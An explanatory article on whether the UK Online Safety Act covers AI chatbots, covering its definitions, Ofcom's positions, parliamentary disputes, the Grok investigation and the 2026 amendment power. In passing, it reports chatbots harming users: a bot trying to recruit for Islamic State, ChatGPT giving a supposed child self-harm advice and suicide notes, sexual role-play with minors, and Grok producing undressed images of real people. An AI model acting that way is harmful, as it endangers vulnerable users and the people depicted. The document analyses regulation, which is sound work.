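# The "chatbot loophole" dispute over the UK Online Safety Act

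## Which AI chatbots does the Online Safety Act cover, and which does it leave out?

The *Online Safety Act 2023* is a United Kingdom law that requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content and that children will encounter content harmful to them. Parliament passed it in October 2023, nearly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but wrote it mainly for search engines and sites where people share things with one another. Between November 2024 and December 2025, ministers, MPs, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, disagreed about whether the Act also covered AI chatbots that talk to one person at a time. The suspected gap became known as the "chatbot loophole", and in 2026 Parliament gave ministers a power to amend the Act to address it.

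Ofcom enforces the Act and writes the codes of practice and guidance under it. It can demand information from companies and fine those that break the rules. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* estimated that more than 100,000 services could be in scope, most of them based overseas. A foreign company has the same duties as a British one if its service has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market.

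The duties that matter for chatbots are in Parts 3 and 5 of the Act. Part 3 applies to user-to-user services and search services. Their providers must assess the risks from illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce them, and give users an easy way to report material and complain. Section 7 adds duties for user-to-user services that children are likely to use. Part 5 applies to services that publish pornography themselves, and its central requirement is a strict age check. A company that runs a chatbot has duties under these parts only if its service meets the definition of a user-to-user service, a search service or a publisher of pornography.

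### The user-to-user test

Under section 3, a user-to-user service is an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows this, even if nobody uses the function and however little of the service's content comes from users. A chatbot app with a "post to the community" button is therefore a user-to-user service even if nobody has ever pressed it.

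What a chatbot writes to a person also counts as "content" that the person "encounters". Section 236 of the Online Safety Act defines content as anything communicated by means of an internet service, publicly or privately, and encountering it as reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it. The difficulty is the phrase "another user".

Most duties on user-to-user services concern user-generated content. Section 55 of the Online Safety Act defines this as content that one user generates on the service, or uploads or shares there, and that another user can encounter through the service. Content made with an automated tool "applied by the user" counts as that user's own, so a platform has to treat a machine-made image that somebody posts like any other post. A bot itself counts as a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and the service's provider does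 not control it. A spam bot that a stranger runs on a social network is therefore a user, but the network's own assistant is not.

A private conversation between a person and a chatbot run by the app's provider contains nothing that one user generated and another user can encounter. The person's message is user-generated, but no other user can see it. The bot is not a user, because the provider controls it. The provider's staff are not users either while they are doing their jobs (section 227), so a moderator who reads the logs does not count as another user. If the bot's reply is the provider's content, no user generated it. If the person "applied" the tool by typing a prompt, so that the reply is legally theirs, there is still no other user who can encounter it.

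Much the same applies to a bot that a social network runs on its own platform. The law firm Winston Taylor points out in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) that although the network is a regulated service, its safety duties concern user-generated content, which excludes the output of an account the network controls, whether a person or a program writes it. This changes once a user reposts what the bot wrote.

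### Search and pornography

A search service is an internet service that is, or includes, a search engine. Section 229 describes a search engine, rather circularly, as something that enables a person to search more than one website or database. A search box that covers only its own site does not qualify. A chatbot that searches the live web seems to qualify, though there are two doubts.

One uncertainty is whether the duties on search services apply when a chatbot, rather than the user, decides to search. Those duties apply to "search content", roughly what users may encounter in or via search results, and section 57 defines those results as content presented "in response to a search request made by the user". Cody Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, points out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that a chatbot often searches on the user's behalf. The user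 asks a question, but the software decides to search and writes the query, so it is not clear that the search request is "made by the user".

Winston Taylor's doubt is about who controls the search engine. Under section 229, a service does not "include" a search engine if whoever controls the engine controls no other part of the service, and some chatbots may be sending their queries to another company's engine. Ofcom has not treated dependence on another company as a barrier for ordinary search, since its overview counts DuckDuckGo and Ecosia as search services although they rely on an index bought from a larger search service. A chatbot company that licenses an index is in much the same position, but one that only passes queries to another company's engine may not be.

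The two commentaries also differ on how much of a chatbot's answer is search content. Rei-Anderson would limit it to what the chatbot finds through search. Winston Taylor notes that the definition is not confined to copies of third-party material, so it could include the model's own summary of the results. The second reading seems more workable, since a chatbot's answer usually blends retrieved material with the model's summary, and a provider could hardly assess one without the other.

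The pornography duties in Part 5 of the Online Safety Act do provide for generative AI. Under section 79, a service counts as publishing or displaying pornographic content even when an automated tool generates it in response to a prompt and only the person who typed the prompt can see or hear it. A private exchange that falls outside Part 3 can therefore be covered by Part 5. The provider must then use age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. Asking people to state their age does not count. This duty has been in force since 17 January 2025.

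But section 79(4) excludes content that consists only of text, or of text with emoji, symbols or a GIF that is not itself pornographic. Written sexual role-play with a chatbot is therefore outside Part 5, however explicit. The exclusion does not cover sound, so Part 5 could apply to the same scene in a synthetic voice, if it is reasonable to assume that its sole or main purpose was sexual arousal. Even where Part 5 applies, it requires only age checks and records of them, and does not limit what the chatbot may show adults.

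### How Ofcom applied the definitions

Ofcom gave its reading on 8 November 2024, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), prompted by an American teenager's death and by chatbots that imitated dead British children. The letter describes several situations in which a chatbot service has duties:

- Users can share what the chatbot produces with other users, for example in a group chat where several people talk to the same bot. This is a user-to-user service.
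- Users can build their own chatbots, including ones that mimic real or fictional people, and make them available to others. This is also a user-to-user service.
- The tool gives "live" results from the internet. Ofcom's example was a health question that the tool answers from advice websites and patient forums. This is a search service.
- The tool can generate pornographic material. The provider needs highly effective age checks.

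Ofcom added that when users share AI-generated material on a user-to-user service, it gets the same treatment as human-made material, wherever they made it. It also wrote that any text, images or videos that user-made chatbots create are user-generated content.

The letter did not state that a chatbot with none of these features was unregulated. A year later, *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported Ofcom's admission that services such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, and quoted Ofcom official Mark Bunting describing the approach as "case by case".

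In its explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation*, published on 18 December 2025, Ofcom wrote that a chatbot is not subject to regulation if it only lets people interact with the chatbot itself and no other users, does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and cannot generate pornographic content. All three conditions must hold. The third is worded more loosely than the statute, because a chatbot that writes erotica can produce pornography in the ordinary sense of the word without coming under Part 5. Elsewhere in the explainer, Ofcom refers more precisely to pornographic "images, video or audio".

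Ofcom (2026) added on 3 February that a chatbot can be in scope even when much of what it generates is not regulated. Whether the provider has duties about a particular reply is therefore a separate question from whether the service is in scope.

### Four examples

A site with a library of user-made characters is in scope because one user writes a character's name, backstory and opening lines, and other users come across them. This material is user-generated content on any reading of the Act.

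The character's replies are harder to classify. In its letter, Ofcom treats them all as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson calls this questionable, because section 55 requires that another user may encounter the content, and a reply in a private chat reaches only the person chatting. Ofcom did not explain its reasoning, but it could justify its position in two ways. The character might be a tool that its creator "applied", in which case the creator generated the reply and the person chatting is the other user. Or the character might itself count as a user, if the platform does not control it.

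Both routes depend on who operates the character. Its creator may have written a few paragraphs of instructions months ago, while the platform runs the model that produces every word. Winston Taylor reads the tool rule as depending on who applies the tool, not who controls it. That reading helps Ofcom somewhat, but the person typing the prompts is at least as plausibly applying the tool as the creator is. The status of these replies is uncertain until a court or an enforcement decision settles the point. The case for regulating the replies is much weaker if the platform made the character itself.

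A general assistant with web search and shareable links is also in scope, probably as both a search service and a user-to-user service. The search function makes it a search service. A link that opens a saved conversation on the provider's site lets someone else encounter the content by means of the service, and that person counts as a user even without an account. Under section 3, a service that meets both definitions is normally a user-to-user service. If its search engine is open to the public, section 4 makes it a "combined service", which has both sets of duties.

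In its *Register of categorised services*, a list of some of the most widely used services, Ofcom classes ChatGPT as a regulated search service and Facebook as a combined service. OpenAI introduced shareable links to ChatGPT conversations in 2023. Ofcom's 2024 letter implies that these links should make ChatGPT a user-to-user service, but Ofcom does not explain on the register why they would not. ChatGPT is in scope either way, but its duties are less certain.

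An answer that this assistant draws from the web is probably search content, though the doubt about who made the search request remains. If the user then shares the conversation through a link, the answer would also be user-generated content under Ofcom's letter.

If the same assistant answers from its training alone, the service is still in scope, because scope depends on what the service can do and not on what it did in one message. But Ofcom wrote in February 2026 that Part 3 does not regulate what a chatbot generates in a one-to-one interaction with no internet search and no sharing with other users. Someone who asks about methods of self-harm on two different days could get one answer from the web and another from the model's training. The provider would have duties about only the first, and the user might not notice the difference.

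Even when a chatbot has a share button, there is some doubt about whether a reply is covered before anyone shares it. Under section 3, which classifies services, a sharing function is enough even if nobody uses it. For a particular piece of content, the test in section 55 is whether another user "may" encounter it, and arguably a reply with a share button meets that test before anyone presses the button. Ofcom's February update supports both readings. In the main text, images are in scope if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", but in a note, user-generated content is content "shared by users with each other".

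A question tabled in the House of Lords on 10 November 2025 concerned how the Act's safety measures applied to chatbot conversations that involved no online search. Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *Internet: Safety*, replied for the government on 25 November that the Act regulated chatbots that let users share content with one another, as well as those that search live websites, and that these services must protect users from illegal content. She specified which services the Act regulated but did not say whether it covered a reply given without a search. She also said that the Secretary of State had asked the department to look for gaps in the Act's coverage, "if any".

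The last example is a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, that has no search function and does not let users share content with each other. Part 3 does not cover the app or anything it writes, including a reply that encourages self-harm. Winston Taylor puts Replika in this group and compares it to a game in which players never meet one another. Under Part 5, the provider must check users' ages if the app can generate pornographic images, video or audio, but not if it offers only written sexual role-play.

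Small design choices can determine whether Part 3 covers an app. Adding a public gallery of users' companions brings the app into Part 3, and removing the gallery may take it out again. Companion chatbots can therefore fall under Part 3. On 15 January 2026 Ofcom opened an *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) because of concerns about age checks on Joi.com, a companion chatbot site. Ofcom relied on the Part 3 duties in sections 12 and 36 rather than on Part 5, which strongly suggests that it regards the site as a user-to-user service.

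### Scope and the size categories

Whether a service is in scope is separate from whether it falls into one of the Act's three categories, which depend largely on size. Under Part 7 of the Act, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, the categories are subsets of services that Part 3 already covers. The government set the thresholds in 2025:

| Category | Kind of service | Monthly UK users | Other condition |
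|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User-to-user | More than 34 million | Uses a content recommender system |
| 1 (alternative) | User-to-user | More than 7 million | Uses a recommender system and lets users forward or share content |
| 2A | Search, or combined | More than 7 million | Not a search tool limited to one topic that runs on another company's engine |
| 2B | User-to-user | More than 3 million | Lets users send direct messages |

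Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) on categorisation explain that every service in scope, categorised or not, has to act on illegal content and, where relevant, on content harmful to children. Categorised services have additional duties, for instance on transparency and, in Categories 1 and 2A, fraudulent advertising.

A chatbot service of any size can be in scope of the Online Safety Act, but size decides which services have additional duties. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee conflated scope with these additional duties in a July 2025 report, where it faulted the Act for an "exclusive focus on size" and recommended a new category for small but risky platforms. A character library with a few thousand users has Part 3 duties if it targets the UK, while a companion app with ten million UK users has none if it has no sharing, search or pornographic output. A new category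 would not cover that app, because only services already in scope can be categorised.

ChatGPT is in Category 2A because of its search engine. In a note to the entry, published on 10 July 2026, Ofcom said it had made no finding that the additional duties apply to the whole chatbot, including content that is not search content. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *OSA categorisation*, interprets the listing as covering only ChatGPT's search function, not the underlying service.

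## What did the Molly Rose Foundation, Ofcom and ministers disagree about?

The incidents behind Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 all involved Character.AI, a site where users create characters for others to talk to. In October 2024 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that users had made bots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly died in 2017, aged 14, after viewing a large amount of online material about suicide and self-harm, and her family later founded the Molly Rose Foundation. Two teenagers murdered Brianna, who was 16, in February 2023. Also in October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a bot that played a *Game of Thrones* character.

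In its letter, Ofcom said fairly clearly that sites of this kind are user-to-user services and have duties under the Act. The Foundation responded that Ofcom also needed to clarify whether anything a bot writes can be "illegal content". Even a service that is in scope, with all the duties about illegal content, may have to do little about its chatbot's replies if those replies cannot be "illegal content" as the Act defines it.

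### Can a chatbot's reply be illegal content?

In written evidence to MPs, Ofcom (2025) said the Act created a new concept of illegal content, meaning content that amounts to one of a set of criminal offences. More than 130 of these are "priority" offences, which Parliament considered the most serious. Many offences depend on what somebody knew or intended. Encouraging suicide, for example, is a crime only if the person intends to encourage or assist it. The false communications offence requires a sender who knows that a message is false and intends it to cause harm that is more than trivial. A chatbot that invents dangerous medical advice may do as much damage as a malicious sender, but nobody knew the advice was false or intended harm.

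Jonathan Hall KC, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had raised the problem in the *Daily Telegraph* in January 2024. He had been talking to bots on Character.AI, one of which posed as a leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. Hall thought that only humans can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to identify a person who is legally responsible for what such a bot says. He also thought the Online Safety Act was unsuited to generative AI, because its provisions on bots seemed to be written for an older kind that repeats material scripted by a human.

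Those provisions include section 192, which sets out how providers must judge whether content is illegal. Providers must treat content as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence, including the mental element, is present, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. If a bot or other automated tool generated the content, the provider applies this test to the person who controls the tool, if known, or otherwise to the person who may be assumed to control it.

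The rule works for a spam bot, because its operator chose the message, but it works much less well for a language model. The company that runs the model controls it in a general way, but nobody there chose the particular sentence or knew that the model would write it, so there is little basis to infer that anyone meant to encourage a suicide. The inference is easier if a user has instructed a character to urge people to hurt themselves, and the platform can treat that user as the person in control. Hall's doubt therefore seems justified for most of what a chatbot writes.

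Ofcom published its guidance on judging illegal content in December 2024. It goes through the offences at length and explains what would give a provider reasonable grounds to judge content illegal, which is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. But intent is difficult to infer from a post, even when a person wrote it. Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director of online safety strategy delivery, told MPs in April 2025 that companies would not find it easy to identify false communications sent with intent to cause harm. Some platforms had already told the same MPs that they did not understand what Ofcom wanted them to do about that offence.

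The state-of-mind problem does not affect all chatbot output. Under section 59 of the Act, content can also be illegal because possessing, viewing or publishing it is an offence. An AI-generated image of child sexual abuse can meet that test without anyone having to attribute a state of mind to the software.

Nor does the problem affect the separate duties to protect children, which depend on what the content does. Ofcom's evidence lists material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders among the kinds of content harmful to children, and this definition does not require intent. If a character on a user-to-user site tells a 14-year-old to starve herself, the reply can be harmful to children in the Act's sense whether or not it is also criminal. (It still has to be user-generated content, which is uncertain for a character's replies.)

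The Act has no equivalent for adults. Parliament removed the proposed duties on legal but harmful material for adults before it passed the Act. If a reply to a suicidal adult is not illegal content, the provider therefore has no safety duty under Part 3 to deal with it. This is why the Foundation's question matters most for written replies to adults on services that everyone agrees are in scope.

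### The hearing of 29 April 2025

In April 2025, five months after the open letter, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. A few days later, on 29 April, LBC's *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns* (2025) quoted Andy Burrows, the Foundation's chief executive, as saying that Ofcom's response to such risks "remains muddled and confused". He accused the regulator of repeatedly declining to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's illegal content duties. If the Act had loopholes, he said, Ofcom should stop dodging the question and explain how to close them.

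Calling Ofcom's position on scope "muddled" was somewhat unfair. The open letter had set out which features bring a chatbot under the Act, and Ofcom's written evidence of 11 April had repeated that coverage of an AI tool depends on what the tool can do. The complaint about illegal content was stronger, because section 192 raises an obvious question about who controls a language model.

On the same day, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Ofcom and the government. Its inquiry was about misinformation after the 2024 Southport murders, when false claims about the killer spread online and riots followed, so chatbots took up only a small part of the session. *Oral evidence* (2025), the committee's transcript, records that the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked Bunting how Ofcom was responding to generative AI, and that Bunting gave a two-part answer.

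He said the Act was "technology-neutral", so it treated AI-generated material that was illegal or harmful to children the same as any other material. Chatbots and character services themselves came under the Act in some circumstances but not necessarily in all, he said, and merely chatting with a chatbot was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act". He offered to work with the government and Parliament to build on the existing law.

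The Foundation wanted to know whether a chatbot's reply can meet the definition of illegal content, but the first part of Bunting's answer only covered what happens to AI material that does. Technology neutrality may even make it harder for a reply to meet the definition, because a law that applies the same test to a machine's words as to a person's will require a state of mind behind both.

A few minutes later the committee's chair, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, asked Bunting to confirm that large language models such as ChatGPT were not defined in any of the "categories of systems" that Ofcom had to regulate. "That is correct," he replied, adding that the Act would cover the models' output where people shared it. Onwurah said the omission seemed to be a large gap, and Bunting agreed.

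Whether Bunting was right depends on what Onwurah meant by "categories". If the word meant kinds of regulated service, he was right, because the Act does not name language models as one. He was also right if it meant Categories 1, 2A and 2B, because Ofcom had not yet put any service into them. But if Onwurah was asking whether ChatGPT had any duties under the Act, Bunting's reply is hard to reconcile with Ofcom's letter. Ofcom wrote there that a tool with live web results counted as a search service, and ChatGPT could already search the web in April 2025.

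Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, gave peers a different answer that October, with Bunting beside her as the other witness. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), she said Ofcom was regulating ChatGPT as a search service because it believed ChatGPT fell within the Act. Ofcom may have firmed up its view over the summer, or Bunting may have agreed too quickly to a loosely worded question in a session that had already run over time. The second explanation seems more likely because Dawes's answer closely follows the 2024 letter.

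John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, was less constrained. He told the hearing that his office had jurisdiction over any processing of personal data, which covers most generative AI products. The office had already taken action over Snapchat's chatbot because the company did not appear to have assessed the risks properly, though the office later accepted that it had. Data protection law applies even if no other user could see the conversation, but it governs how a company handles personal information, not whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous.

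The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, appeared next. Gardner told her that the Act "certainly" did not cover generative AI or deepfakes. Jones replied that the government thought the Act "does cover generative AI", in the sense that it was technology-neutral and designed with the future in mind. When Onwurah asked how, Jones said the Act applied to posts wherever they originated.

Onwurah then suggested that the Act covered content produced by generative AI but not services such as ChatGPT, because such services were not among its categories. Jones accepted that services had to meet the Act's qualifying conditions and went back to AI-generated posts that people share. Her official Talitha Rowland, the department's director for security and online harm, listed the routes to coverage in Ofcom's letter (sharing, searching and pornography). Rowland conceded that coverage was "not totally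 comprehensive" but said it was wrong to say that the Act did not capture these services at all.

Most of these statements are compatible once content and services are kept apart:

| Speaker | On AI-generated content | On AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Bunting | Same treatment as other content if illegal or harmful to children | Some chatbots in scope; merely chatting probably not |
| Jones | In scope when people share it as posts | Must meet the Act's conditions |
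| Rowland | No separate answer | In scope if they have certain features; gaps remain |

Bunting and Rowland agreed on nearly everything. Jones did not contradict them on the law, but her opening claim was much broader than her explanation of it. A parent who heard that the Act "does cover generative AI" would reasonably assume that it covered a companion app on a child's phone, which it may not. Bunting came closest to telling the committee this when he said "probably not", and nobody asked Jones about such an app.

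A plainer contradiction that day concerned misinformation. Bunting agreed that the Act does not cover it, apart from the false communications offence. Jones told the same MPs that the codes on illegal harms and on children did cover misinformation and disinformation. Rowland tried to reconcile the two statements by explaining that some false material is also illegal or harmful to children. Computer Weekly's *Government and Ofcom disagree about scope of Online Safety Act* (2025) reported the hearing as a split over misinformation and did not mention chatbots.

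### The committee's finding and the Foundation's letter about Meta

In paragraph 75 of *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, published on 11 July 2025, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said there appeared to be "contradiction and confusion" between regulators and government over what the Act could do. The committee expected ministers and senior Ofcom officials to be "fully aligned" in their understanding of the Act, particularly on misinformation and generative AI, and said Ofcom had at times seemed complacent.

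The finding is well supported on misinformation. On generative AI, the evidence supports the charge of "confusion" but mostly not that of "contradiction". The main text contrasts Jones's claim that the Act covers generative AI with Ofcom's more cautious evidence, but omits her acknowledgement a moment later that AI services have to qualify to be covered. In a note to the report, the committee also confuses the Act's scope with its size categories, equating user-to-user services with Category 1 and search services with Category 2A. Onwurah may have made the same mistake when she asked about "categories", which would help explain why the answers were so unclear.

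The committee's recommendation did not depend on whether the finding was correct. MPs called for the government to pass legislation that gives generative AI platforms their own duties.

The government's next written answer was more precise. A peer had asked how the Act applied to chatbot providers, including those that host bots made by users, and whether children's safety required more guidance or legislation. In its reply of 4 August (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), the department listed almost exactly the same ways a chatbot could fall under the Act as Ofcom had in its letter, and dropped the broad claim about generative AI. It did not say what the Act left out, but said the Secretary of State would not hesitate to strengthen the law.

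The Foundation next intervened over Meta, which was certainly in scope. In August 2025, reports revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta then announced interim changes meant to stop the bots engaging with teenagers on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and potentially inappropriate romantic topics. The Foundation wrote to Dawes to ask for an investigation.

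The Foundation claimed that Meta might have breached its duty to assess risks. Platforms had to complete their assessments of content harmful to children by late July, and the Foundation argued that Meta had dealt with foreseeable dangers only after press coverage and political pressure. In its letter, the Foundation also asked why none of Ofcom's investigations under the Act, more than 40 by then, concerned a large platform owned by one of the biggest technology companies.

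This approach avoided the question of whether a standalone chatbot is in scope, since Facebook and Instagram are plainly user-to-user services. But the children's risk assessment is largely about user-generated content, and what Meta's own assistant writes probably does not count, because Meta controls the assistant. The Foundation's case is better where the chatbot is a persona that another user created. Meta's failure to anticipate the problem may have been a serious safety failing without being a breach of the Act.

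Dawes took a broader view in October. She told peers that companies Ofcom already regulated were adding chatbots, and that the Act covered these chatbots because it did not matter whether technology or a person ran them. Her view supports the Foundation's assumption that Meta's bots came under Meta's duties. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act's exclusion of accounts that the provider controls, which applies whether a person or a program writes the replies.

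### The official responses of October 2025

Dawes was also more open about the gaps than ministers had been. Asked about AI chatbots on 14 October, she said the Act would not catch some services, including some "self-standing" chatbots, "in the way that we would want", and that she would be very surprised if Parliament did not want to amend it at some point. But when Lord Knight of Weymouth asked whether Ofcom would publish the changes it recommended to the Secretary of State, Dawes said it was reluctant to, because changing the law was for the government and Parliament, and talk of future legislation might distract companies from complying with the existing rules.

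That directly answered half of Burrows's April request. Ofcom now publicly acknowledged a gap, but would discuss possible remedies only with the government. MPs and campaigners therefore had to work out for themselves what Ofcom thought the Act was missing, although there is a reasonable case for a regulator staying out of legislative politics.

Three days later, on 17 October, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's and Ofcom's responses to its July report. The government rejected the recommendation to legislate for generative AI platforms, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports. It argued that the Act already covered generative AI, according to PoliticsHome's *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns*. *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin,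 adds that ministers pointed to the work of Ofcom and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Wiggin found that the government's response contained a lot of discussion but few commitments, and that much of it defended Ofcom.

Ofcom and the government both resisted new obligations for generative AI and argued that existing powers and frameworks were enough, according to MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025). This is in tension with what Dawes had told peers that week, but the two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because Ofcom could think that some chatbots escaped the Act and still prefer to enforce existing law before Parliament added to it.

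The government's argument had the same weakness as Jones's statement in April. The Act regulated some AI services and applied to AI-generated material that people shared on platforms, but neither fact was a reason to reject legislation for the services it didn't cover. Nor does the AI Security Institute's testing of models give companion app providers any duty to their users.

Onwurah said the committee was "not convinced" by this argument and that the government urgently needed to plug the gaps in the Act, PoliticsHome reported. That week, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the same outlet only that the government would keep looking at Ofcom's "realm of enforcement".

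## Why did the government decide to change the law, and what did it change?

The government rejected the call to legislate for generative AI platforms on 17 October 2025. But on 3 December, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that the Online Safety Act did not cover every AI chatbot and that she would change the law if necessary. In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers a power to extend the Act to the chatbots it did not cover. Nothing changes for chatbot companies until ministers use that power to make regulations, which they do not appear to have done.

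### November and December 2025

On 4 November a peer told the House of Lords about research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT gave a supposed 13-year-old advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote suicide notes within 72 minutes. The peer asked whether Ofcom would treat ChatGPT and other chatbots as search engines. The minister replied that Ofcom would regulate any AI service that searches the live internet as a search service. Later in the exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the minister told peers that "AI chatbots are in scope of the Act" and warned against the idea that "AI services are escaping regulation". By the end, the minister was saying only that "many AI chatbots" were in scope. The point about live search was a fair answer on ChatGPT, but it did not help users of companion apps that never search the internet.

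Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was more careful in the Commons on 12 November. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), he said that "some chatbots" were in scope and that Kendall had commissioned work on whether the legislation had gaps. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, reminded him that the government had just refused her committee's call for legislation, and asked when the Act covered a chatbot's advice. Narayan again named live search and user-to-user engagement. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then said that the Act did not cover one-to-one conversations, where some of the most acute harms occur. Narayan did not dispute this in the exchange, which Westminster Brief also carries, and promised to report the review's findings to the House.

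Neither of Kendall's published letters to Ofcom from these weeks mentions chatbots. In the first, *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, dated 27 October, Kendall (2025) pressed the regulator on the additional duties for categorised services, the fees that companies pay, and antisemitism. She wrote again on 12 November, the day of the Commons exchange, to express "deep disappointment" at delays to the categorised duties. In public, she complained that Ofcom was implementing the existing Act too slowly, while her department privately considered what the Act left out.

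She answered that question on 3 December, in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She said she had asked officials whether all AI chatbots were covered by the Act, and "my understanding from their work is that they are not". She was now looking at how to cover them, and "if that requires legislation, then that is what we will do". Asked later whether she expected another Online Safety Act, she said the existing one would not be fully in force until autumn 2027. But she said she was especially worried about chatbots and "will act to fill those gaps".

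On the public record, the department changed its position because of the officials' review. It seems unlikely that the department learned much from it. Talitha Rowland, one of its directors, had conceded to the same committee in April that there were gaps, and Ofcom's chief executive had told peers the same in October. The law had not changed in the meantime, but the department had a new minister, Kendall, who had been in the job for about three months, and it was under more pressure. MPs and peers were now raising suicides linked to chatbots, and Kendall mentioned both the general concern and Onwurah's question of the previous month when she announced the finding. She also distanced herself slightly from the October refusal, which she said had come just after her appointment.

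Kendall pressed Ofcom to act before any new law was in place. She told MPs she would ask it to set out what it expected of the chatbots that the Act did cover, and UKTN's *Tech Secretary demands action to protect children from AI chatbots* (2025) reported her call for "immediate action" under existing powers. Ofcom published its explainer on chatbots two weeks later. Her department's written answers did not yet go as far as she had. On 22 December Narayan told an MP only that the government would "further consider the role of chatbots", according to the reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

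### What Ofcom could and could not investigate over Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late 2025, users were prompting it to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children, and the images spread across X, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Ofcom demanded an explanation from X in early January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026. Three days later, X said it had stopped people from using the Grok account to create intimate images (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

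The investigation concerns X's ordinary duties as a user-to-user service. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties to assess the risks from illegal content and to protect users from it, and the equivalent duties for children. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service.

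In most respects, the Act applied easily to this case. An image that a user posts on X is user-generated content even if a machine made it, as the law firm Katten points out in *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms*. The difficulty about a machine's state of mind also mostly disappears, because a person usually asked for the image or shared it.

The exception is an image that the Grok account posts in reply to a request, because X controls that account. Ofcom could argue that the image legally belongs to the person who typed the request. It could also rely on somebody else reposting the image, which is a safer argument but would not cover the original post.

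People could also use Grok outside X, on its own app and website. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that Ofcom could not open a case over illegal images made on the standalone service, because the Act does not cover making them there. The Act might still apply to the service as a search service.

The same model could therefore make the same illegal picture in two places, but the provider would have a duty to reduce the risk in only one. The person who made it might be committing a crime in either place. If the standalone service could produce pornographic images, Part 5 would require the provider to check users' ages, but an age check does not stop an adult from making a sexual image of a colleague.

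Ofcom's investigation into X was still open when Ofcom last updated the case page on 14 October 2026, nine months after the investigation began. The Grok case therefore shows which services Ofcom can investigate, but it does not yet show whether the duties work.

Kendall had acknowledged the gap before Ofcom opened the case, but the Grok images made it much harder to ignore, because the regulator was now saying publicly that it could not act on illegal images from a famous product. The images may also have influenced the government's choice of remedy. The deaths that MPs raised in November involved written conversations, and much of what a chatbot writes in such conversations may be legal. The Grok images mainly raised the problem of illegal content, which the government then legislated on.

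### From the February announcement to the April Act

The prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced the change on 16 February 2026. In its press release, *PM: “No platform gets a free pass”* (2026), the UK government promised to "shut a legal loophole and force all AI chatbot providers" to comply with the illegal content duties. The notes to editors describe a weaker measure, a change to the Crime and Policing Bill that would "allow the government to require" providers outside the Act to protect users from illegal content. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation called the package a "welcome downpayment" and asked for a new Online Safety Act.

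The UK government explained its choice to Parliament on 2 March in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026). It said, more plainly than any minister had in 2025, that services that answer only from their underlying model and have no sharing function "remain unregulated". It gave several reasons for taking a power instead of writing the duties into the bill. Chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks, so the duties might need tailoring. The government would not have evidence about which measures would be effective until it had consulted. A power would also let ministers act after that consultation without waiting for another suitable bill.

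The memorandum is also more tentative than the press release, which referred to "all AI chatbot providers". It says regulations would follow "if the evidence supports this course of action", and could exempt some kinds of service or apply only above a threshold.

Peers wanted something more immediate. On 18 March, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC expected the government to resist them because it preferred regulation. The amendments probably did not survive. Wiggin lists an offence of this kind alongside the new ministerial power and a rule on companies' criminal liability, but Part 17 of the final Act, which contains both the power and the liability rule, has no such offence. The law firm Stephenson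 Harwood's account of the enacted law, *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, doesn't mention one either.

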